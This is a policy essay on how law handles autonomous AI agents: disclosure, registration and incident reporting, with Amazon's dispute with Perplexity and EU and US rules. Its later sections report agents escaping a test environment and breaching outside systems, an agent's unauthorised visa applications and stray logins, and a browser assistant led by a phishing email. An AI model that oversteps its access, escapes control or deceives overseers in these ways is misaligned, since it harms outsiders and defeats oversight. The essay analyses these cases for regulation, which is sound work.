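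Under these rules, the haulier still wouldn't learn what the agent may sign. International model rules don't fill this gap, and they bind nobody until a country adopts them. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the United Nations trade law body, UNCITRAL, adopted in 2024, confirms that a contract is not invalid merely because automated systems made it. It also generally attributes a system's actions to whoever uses it, but leaves any duty to disclose the system to other laws.

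Under the Model Law, a party dealing with an automated system may not rely on the system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected that action and the other party knew or should have known that. A haulier that had received an authority notice would therefore find it harder to enforce an absurdly generous contract above the limit stated in the notice.

The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* (2025) cover the reverse case, in which a consumer's assistant buys from a business. They favour telling the business that an assistant is acting, but discourage the business from obstructing it. The two go together because a business that can recognise an assistant can also refuse to serve it.

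### Amazon and the shopping agents

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, is largely about that power to refuse. Perplexity's Comet browser contains an assistant that can shop for a user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant its own user-agent string, the text browsers use to identify themselves to websites. Amazon could have used that string to block the assistant.

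Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Search Engine Journal's summary, Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions. CX Dive quotes the company comparing Comet to "an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". A federal district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily barred the Comet assistant from Amazon's store.

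The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, and that the assistant was a tool. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

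This doesn't give agents a right to conceal themselves. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court left open tort claims and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A website can therefore demand identification by contract, at least from customers who have agreed to its terms.

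The decision may be bad for deployers. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users instead. Under the court's reasoning, if the freight broker's agent enters a customer's system, the broker seems to be the one gaining access, so it could not simply blame the developer.

Amazon has since tried other means. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, objecting that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse cannot see users' passwords or payment details.

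Amazon has some legitimate reasons for wanting to know. In its October letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) cited press coverage of security audits in which Comet followed a phishing email to a malicious site and prompted its user for banking details. But Amazon also complained that outside agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, and it has its own shopping agent, Rufus. A general duty to identify shopping agents would help Amazon both protect customers and keep out competitors. If lawmakers impose such a duty, they should at the same time decide when a dominant store may turn away an identified agent.

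### Identifiers that a counterparty can check

A user-agent string is weak evidence because any program can send any string. Cryptographic signatures are harder to fake. A developer publishes one key and keeps a matching key private, and its agent signs every request with the private key. The website uses the published key to check that the request came from that developer's agent and that nobody altered it on the way.

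Such a signature identifies the developer but doesn't show that the deployer authorised the deal. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose adding a credential for delegation. One digital token identifies the user, another the agent, and a third records what the user has allowed the agent to do. The broker could issue a token showing that its agent may sign haulage contracts, and a checking service could answer yes or no when a haulier submitted a price. The haulier would get the authority notice it needs without learning the $50,000 limit.

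The EU may already have part of the infrastructure. The European Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity and authorisations through the EU's digital identity wallets and the proposed European Business Wallets, but it doesn't require them to.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking an AI system's identifier to other information about the system, possibly including its history of incidents. The broker's customers would value that history, but the broker would have to record the stray login against its own agent. A company could also escape an agent's record by retiring the agent and registering a new copy, unless the identifier is tied to the deployer.

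The AI Disclosures Project argues that disclosure should work like an internet protocol, with a shared format that machines can read and act on, and that it should start small and evolve. This suits agents better than a written label because an agent could check thousands of credentials an hour, far more than a haulier's dispatcher could. A shared format would also cover dealings between two agents, which Article 50(1) largely leaves out.

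Voluntary identifiers don't meet Milgrom's condition that the audience can tell when something is missing. An AI agent's unsigned request through a customer's own browser looks much like one from a human shopper, so a website may not know there was anything to disclose. The website could demand proof from everybody, but then human customers would have to prove that they are human.

### How people respond to a machine notice

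Early experiments suggested that telling customers they were dealing with a machine could reduce sales. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company. The company randomly assigned customers to human staff or to chatbots, some of which disclosed that they were chatbots. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, the purchase rate fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

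These results come from people who had rarely spoken to a capable machine, on calls that followed a rigid structure. Even then, customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to how a haulier would react in 2026.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested cooperation instead of sales in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Participants repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. The researchers told some participants the truth about whether they faced a human or a bot, and misled others. Bots that participants took for humans elicited more cooperation than real humans did, but this advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing a bot. Participants did not overcome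 their bias against bots even after experiencing the bot's cooperative play.

A more recent experiment comes closer to the haulier's position, because the AI acted for a person who bore the consequences. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) had 3,552 participants play economic games in which ChatGPT could take over a player's decisions. People who knew ChatGPT was deciding for the other player were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative. The researchers found no such harm when people were unsure whether they faced a human or the AI. Participants also delegated to ChatGPT more often when the other side would not be told, so a duty to give notice may reduce the use of agents as well as change how people treat them.

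*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments and finds that people who admit to using AI in their work are trusted less than people who say nothing. This held whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. A broker therefore has a reason to keep quiet unless it expects to be found out, in which case it should disclose first. These experiments mostly concern people who use AI as a tool, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that negotiates by itself.

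People are sometimes willing to deal with a disclosed agent. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to interviews with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, or let them choose. Humans made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and 78% of those given a choice picked the AI. Job applicants may feel they can hardly refuse, but the result shows that people will accept an agent for something important when they expect it to treat them well.

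Disclosure may also lead some people to take advantage of an agent. In a later version of the vending machine experiment, which Gardhouse and colleagues also describe, the system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters and gave away a games console. People there knew that an AI ran the shop and enjoyed testing it. A haulier that knew it was bargaining with an agent might look for similar weaknesses, and the broker could lose money even if disclosure didn't reduce anyone's trust.

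### Lost trust as a cost or a choice

Critics of machine notices can point to deals that would have benefited both sides but fell through because of prejudice. These losses were real in the cooperation games, where the researchers could measure them for both players. If the broker's agent is more reliable than its human staff, a haulier that refuses to deal with the agent may lose money too.

Lost sales are weaker evidence of harm. Luo and colleagues measured purchases, which reflect the seller's success but not whether customers needed the product. Some customers may have saved money by hanging up. Others may have preferred not to discuss their finances with a machine, and a seller is not entitled to a sale that depends on hiding something the customer cares about.

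A haulier's distrust may also be justified, because the broker usually knows how often the agent books loads that don't exist and the haulier doesn't. If hauliers avoid agents for that reason, the broker can win them back by publishing the agent's error rate or promising to pay for wasted trips. A broker that concealed its use of an agent would have no incentive to do either.

The loss of trust also makes voluntary disclosure less likely. A broker that discloses its agent may lose hauliers to a rival that hides one, even if the first broker's agent is safer. A mandate would put brokers that use agents on equal terms, but brokers with human staff would keep an advantage for as long as the prejudice lasted. If the disclosure also named someone who can correct mistakes, hauliers might be less distrustful, and they could contact that person instead of refusing the deal.

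## Registering an agent with a regulator before it is used

A notice to a haulier covers only one agent in one deal. If firms had to register their agents with a regulator, it could see before anything went wrong who was running agents and what those agents could do.

A firm that registers gives the regulator certain facts and then goes ahead, whereas a firm that needs a licence has to wait for permission, which the regulator can refuse. Suppose a freight broker moves its contracting agent to a new model three times a year. Under a registration rule, it would file three updates. If every change needed a new licence and each approval took 90 days, the broker would spend 270 days a year waiting to use models it had already chosen. Some regimes fall in between, letting a firm start operating once it registers but allowing the regulator to stop it later by striking it off the register.

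### Trading algorithms

The closest working precedent is MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, which has applied since January 2018. Its definition of algorithmic trading is close to the definition of an autonomous agent. It covers trading in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention.

Under Article 17, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must notify its home regulator and the regulator of each trading venue it uses, but it doesn't need approval for each algorithm. The home regulator can ask for a description of the firm's strategies, its trading limits, its main controls and its test results. Exchanges must also require members to mark each order that an algorithm generates, identifying the algorithm and the person responsible. High-frequency traders must keep chronological records of all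 their orders, including cancelled ones.

The notification contains little information, but it gives the regulator a list of firms to question. The Dutch markets regulator studied its proprietary trading firms in 2023 and found that they used machine learning in 80% to 100% of their trading algorithms. In 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which kept the EU rules after Brexit, published a review that found gaps in controls at some of the trading firms it sampled. The EU's markets authority, ESMA, concluded in 2021 that the regime had broadly met its objectives but suggested simplifying it. Supervisors have published much less about whether the notifications prevented any losses.

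Trading rules don't prevent every mistake. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million in 2024. They had good records of what happened and clear rules to enforce, but these hadn't prevented the sale.

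MiFID II also has the advantage that most firms that notify under Article 17 already need a licence to trade, so they have a supervisor and a lot to lose by lying to it. A general register of agents would lack this advantage because nobody supervises, for example, a freight broker's software in that way.

### Regulation AT and source code

In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed stricter rules called Regulation AT. The rules would have required some firms that traded with their own money to register for the first time. They would also have required firms to keep the source code of their algorithms and show it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena.

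The source code requirement drew the strongest opposition. Trading firms regard their code as their most valuable secret, and they doubted that the government could protect it from hackers. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, argued that owners can contest a subpoena for their property, and that the rule would take this protection away. A revised proposal in 2016 required either a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners, and reduced the estimated number of firms covered from about 420 to 120. Critics still objected, and in 2020 the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal and adopted general principles that leave exchanges to write rules against disruptive electronic trading.

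The case for demanding code is even weaker for AI agents. An expert can often work out what a conventional trading program will do by reading its code. A modern agent's behaviour depends mostly on a model with billions of numerical parameters, which nobody can read that way, and the deployer usually rents the model without having a copy of it. A regulator would learn more from the agent's permissions and its record of actions, which can be disclosed without revealing the developer's secrets.

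### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act creates a mostly public database. Under Article 49, who has to register depends on Annex III, a list of sensitive areas such as education, employment, credit and law enforcement (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

| Who registers | What they register | Main contents of the entry |
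|---|---|---|
| Provider | A high-risk system in a listed area | Purpose, basic operating logic, status, countries, instructions for use |
| Provider | A system in a listed area that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Purpose, status, the exemption it relies on |
| Public authority | Its use of a high-risk system | Its identity, a link to the provider's entry, summaries of impact assessments |

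Police and migration systems go into a section of the database that the public can't see, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. A public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the database is not allowed to use it.

Private deployers don't appear in the table. If a thousand companies rent the same high-risk agent to screen job applicants, the database will contain one entry from its provider and nothing about the companies. Private deployers that provide public services, assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance must still assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights and notify a regulator of the results.

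Most business agents fall outside the database because buying, selling, bookkeeping and coding aren't on the list in Annex III. The freight broker's agent probably needs no entry if it deals with haulage companies. It could need one if the hauliers are self-employed drivers, because Annex III covers access to self-employment and systems that allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or characteristics. An agent that gives the best loads to drivers who accepted low prices last month may be allocating tasks according to their behaviour.

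In that case the broker might have to register. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A broker that rented a general business agent and used it to rank drivers could take on all of a provider's duties, perhaps without realising it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act was written on the assumption that a system has clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk once it is in use. An agent that its users can redirect with a new instruction has neither.

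The amendments of July 2026 kept the registration requirement in the second row of the table, for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. The Commission had tried to abolish it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), but lawmakers shortened the entry instead. A provider no longer has to summarise why it thinks its system is exempt, though it must write down its assessment and authorities can ask for it. This saves very little work, since the provider has to do the assessment anyway, and it makes a doubtful exemption harder for outsiders to spot.

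It is unclear when the duty to register begins. The European Union's amending regulation postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, to December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The duty to register is in Section 5 of that chapter, as the European Commission's *Article 71* page shows, so its original date of 2 August 2026 formally still applies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* includes a report that the database step appeared to have been delayed to the second half of 2027, but that companies might still have to register by August 2026. More likely, the duty has little effect yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed.

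The delay also lets some providers avoid registering their agents. Once the high-risk rules start, they will apply to a private firm's existing system only if its design later changes significantly. A provider that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 may never have to register it, unless an update counts as a significant change. Agents change often, so regulators will have to decide whether replacing the underlying model qualifies.

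### The AI AGENT Act

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes a registry of trusted agents run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. The bill would give users a right to send an agent to a large online platform on their behalf, which bears directly on Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. The platform would have to admit the agent on fair terms, and the agent's provider would have to register.

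Under the U.S. Senate's June discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a provider registers before its agent uses a platform's interface. The FTC may let the provider register by self-attestation, which means vouching for its own compliance. The FTC or an approved certification body evaluates the registration within 180 days. It can later remove a provider that breaks its duties, which include protecting users' data, following their instructions and keeping real-time records of what the agent does. A platform may refuse any agent whose provider hasn't registered.

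The draft is unclear about whether an agent can start work during those 180 days. The provider has to register first, but the evaluation comes afterwards, which suggests that the agent can. If the FTC decided that a registration counted only once the evaluation was complete, registration would work as a licensing system, with a wait of up to six months.

Unlike a plain duty to report, registration would give providers a good reason to comply, because it brings access to platforms that might otherwise block them. But the register could miss agents that do not need this access. The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, and Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, describes the bill as focused on agents that consumers use for shopping and similar tasks. The freight broker's agent negotiates with hauliers by email and does not need a platform's interface,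 so it could stay off the register.

Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that Warner introduced the bill on the day OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The register would not have listed those agents, because nobody had meant to send them to Hugging Face. The records and security standards the bill requires might be more useful against such failures than the register.

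The bill went to the Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's record. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### What an entry should contain

An entry that gave only the name of the agent and its provider would tell a regulator almost nothing about the danger. A better starting point is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response from July 2026 to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The company suggested several measures of how much an agent exposes a firm to loss. It sells AI insurance and certifies agents, so it would benefit if firms had to produce this information. It also proposed the measures for financial institutions and their supervisors to monitor, not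 for a public register, but they fit other businesses well. The broker might fill them in like this:

| Measure | Contracting agent |
|---|---|
| Financial actions it can start | Signing haulage contracts |
| Value and speed | Up to $50,000 per contract, 20 contracts an hour |
| Records it can read | Hauliers' bank details, customers' shipping schedules |
| Outsiders it can reach | Any haulier with an email address |
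| Systems it depends on | One rented model, one agent platform, customers' booking systems |
| Time to detect and reverse an error | Three hours to detect; reversal needs the haulier's consent |

A regulator can do simple arithmetic with these answers. The most the agent could commit the broker to before anyone noticed is

$50,000 × 20 contracts an hour × 3 hours = $3 million.

This figure is a ceiling and does not measure how likely the error is. Halving the time to detection would lower the ceiling by as much as halving the signing limit, and the sales team might object to it less.

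The company's remaining measure is the number of institutions or business lines that share a model, platform or data source. The broker can't know how many rivals use the same ones, but a regulator that holds every firm's entries can count them. If 300 similar brokers rent the same model and a faulty update affects them all, their combined ceiling is 900 million dollars. No insurer, investor or haulier could work out that total from a single firm's disclosures, which is probably the best argument for a central register.

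Such a register shouldn't be fully public, because that would expose signing limits and give thieves a list of agents that can read bank details. The public part could name the deployer, the agent's job and a person to contact, while only regulators could see the rest. Even then, the regulator would have to protect a valuable target, much as critics of Regulation AT warned.

Entries also go out of date. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company lists changes that should prompt a firm to reassess an agent, including a new model version, new tools, wider permissions and a higher approval threshold. Requiring firms to report all of these would overwhelm the regulator with updates. The regulator could instead require a new filing only when an agent goes beyond its "operating envelope", the underwriting company's term for the tasks, limits and systems for which the firm approved it. Firms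 would then not have to report a change of model within the same envelope, though it might alter how often the agent makes mistakes.

Firms will argue about which systems must be registered. Certavixx Technologies' *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, another vendor's response to the consultation, warns that a firm could call an agent a "workflow tool" or "copilot" to escape the rules. It recommends classifying systems by their authority, connections and speed, and by how easily someone can reverse their actions. A duty that applied to any software that can sign a contract worth more than $10,000 without approval would be harder to avoid than one that applied to "AI agents", though it would also cover some old programs that nobody worries about.

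### New York's hiring law

New York City's experience with hiring algorithms suggests that many firms would not register their agents, or would decide they didn't have to. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

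In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 373 employers with no audit report found did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used tools covered by the law, and others may have decided that theirs left enough to human judgement to be exempt. Employers make that decision themselves and don't have to publish it, so an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

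The city's enforcement agency did little better. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the agency had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. A rejected applicant rarely knows that an algorithm was involved, so it isn't surprising that few complained. A haulier that doesn't know it dealt with an agent would be just as unlikely to complain.

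The law required each employer to publish on its own website. A central register would be easier to search, but firms could still stay silent. One remedy is to require every firm above a certain size to file a return, even if only to state that it has no agents with the listed powers. A firm that hid an agent would then have to make a false statement, which is riskier than saying nothing and easier to punish. The AI Act similarly requires providers to register systems that they consider exempt. The broker could still omit the sales team's agent from its return, unless the rule also required managers to look for it.

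### Cruise's account of a crash

A regulator that can withdraw a firm's licence can act much faster if the firm misleads it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met officials of California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day and showed them a video. According to the department, the footage it saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention the dragging. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had intended the video to "speak for itself", but that connection problems had probably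 kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging.

On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver because the cars were not safe for public use and the company had misrepresented their safety. It didn't first have to prove in court that Cruise had lied. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service across the country, and its chief executive resigned the next month. Cruise also paid fines in separate federal cases, including one under a crash-reporting order for automated vehicles. The fines came to a few million dollars at most, far less than the cost of being unable to operate.

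A freight broker that only had to register its agent would risk much less than one that needed approval to use it. If the broker told the regulator that the agent had "accessed a customer's system" but left out the borrowed credentials, the regulator might be able to fine the broker but not stop the agent. Letting the regulator suspend a registration, and with it the right to use the agent, would narrow this difference without making every firm wait for approval before using an agent.

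The regulator would also need a way to discover the omission. Cruise's crash happened on a public street, with a victim and emergency crews at the scene, and a second agency knew about the dragging. The only full record of the broker's stray login may be in the broker's and customer's logs, and the customer might not have noticed anything.

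## Reporting incidents to a regulator

A regulator would probably hear about the freight broker's stray login to a customer's system only if someone were legally required to report it. Incident-reporting laws usually give a firm only days to notify a public authority.

Aviation and medicine have had laws requiring incident reports for decades, but such laws are new to AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted them for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task). Three American states have since passed similar laws, and in October 2026 the White House announced that reporting was mandatory.

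### Who has to report

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
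| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Department of Financial Services | Much the same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | State emergency agency and attorney general | Much the same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Civil penalty |
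| White House statement | "All AI companies" | The federal government | Security incidents and rogue behaviour | No fixed period reported | None given |

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, a provider can meet a short deadline by sending an incomplete report and finishing it later. It must also investigate the incident, but may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause without first telling the authority. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that regulators can fine a provider and also restrict or withdraw its product.

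Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But like the duty to register, it probably has little effect until December 2027, when the postponed definition of a high-risk system starts to apply.

Since 2 August, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had the power to enforce Article 55. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

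The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. It defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or theft or modification of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident
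- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception rule can apply before anyone gets hurt.

Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition and that both laws take effect at the beginning of 2027. The reporting duty in Illinois may start later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives January 2027 as the general start but says that many obligations begin in 2028, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties of large developers from 1 January 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI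 Safety Law* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period in Illinois starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so it can start before the developer is certain.

The White House statement has the widest scope and the weakest legal basis. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the administration's AI task force called reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out. A company that ignored the statement could therefore argue that it had broken no law, though few large AI companies would want a dispute with a government that buys and regulates their products.

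### What deployers have to report

The broker is not a provider of a high-risk system, a developer of a frontier model or an AI company, so it would not have to report the login under any of the rules in the table. If its agent did count as high-risk, Article 26 of the AI Act would require the broker to report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities. That duty is in one of the postponed sections, so it starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

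Deployers do have duties under laws that aren't about AI. All 50 American states require companies to notify people of breaches that expose certain personal information (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026). If the broker's agent leaked hauliers' bank details, the broker would probably have to tell them. A listed broker might also have to file a Form 8-K. The login exposed no personal information and cost shareholders nothing, so neither duty would apply.

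This leaves the duty with developers, which may never hear of an incident like the login because the state laws do not require the broker to tell them. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but its emergency office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. A stray login is also far below the threshold for a critical safety incident.

### Four incidents from 2026

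The laws had their first real tests in 2026, when agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions that affected outsiders.

| Incident | When it happened | Who told an authority | Did a law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face | July | OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, and told the public on 21 July | Disputed in the EU; no in California |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | OpenAI told Australia's government in September | No clear duty |
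| OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry | May | Nobody filed a formal report; outside researchers told the public in September | Disputed in the EU |
| An Anthropic test model submitted 20 American visa applications | May and August | Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October | No clear duty |

In the Medicare case, according to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised, saying it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its own investigation first. A rule like Article 73, which sets a deadline and allows an incomplete first report, addresses this problem. But Australia had no such rule for AI developers, and its data-breach law puts the duty to report on the organisation that holds the personal information, not on the intruder.

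The RubyGems case became public only because independent security researchers described it, saying that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports OpenAI's reply that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, but if OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, that case may not have been serious enough to report.

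Anthropic's model made the visa applications by filling in a public form on the State Department's website. Aydogan quotes an official as saying that none of the applications had been processed and no agency system had been compromised. A rule that required companies to report breaches would therefore miss the case unless it also covered unauthorised actions. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the case prompted the White House task force's statement, which came the day after Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic therefore disclosed the case before the government had announced a duty to report it.

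### Whether the Hugging Face breach was a "serious incident"

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague.

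Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face breach, because the breach caused none of these harms. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the breach, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

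The clause most likely to create a duty to report is the one on "serious harm to property". California's law defines property to include intangible things, but the EU definition leaves open whether a compromised server or a copied file counts, and how much harm is serious. The clause on fundamental rights could also create a duty, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, but that would depend on whose data the agents reached. A court could reasonably rule either way, so a developer that wants to avoid reporting an incident could argue that it has no duty to do so.

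Even if the breach was serious enough, the Act may not apply to it. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the dispute, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the arguments. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent has been put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

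Scannell's reading seems closer to the text. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape isn't obviously such a test. The Commission's reading serves the law's purpose better, since an intrusion does the victim the same damage whether or not the agent was on sale. If Scannell is right, the EU's reporting duty has a large gap, because developers run their newest and least understood models in tests first.

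The case was clearer in California, where state officials said the breach did not meet the mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The breach killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Deception can also trigger a report, but only if the model deceived its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met this standard.

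### The AI Office's questions

A regulator that already knows about an incident can ask for more information without deciding whether the firm had to report it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of the most capable models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

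The AI Office then requested information about the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged them insufficient. Its requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Office also asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

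*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. People familiar with the matter suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, a separate duty from reporting. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

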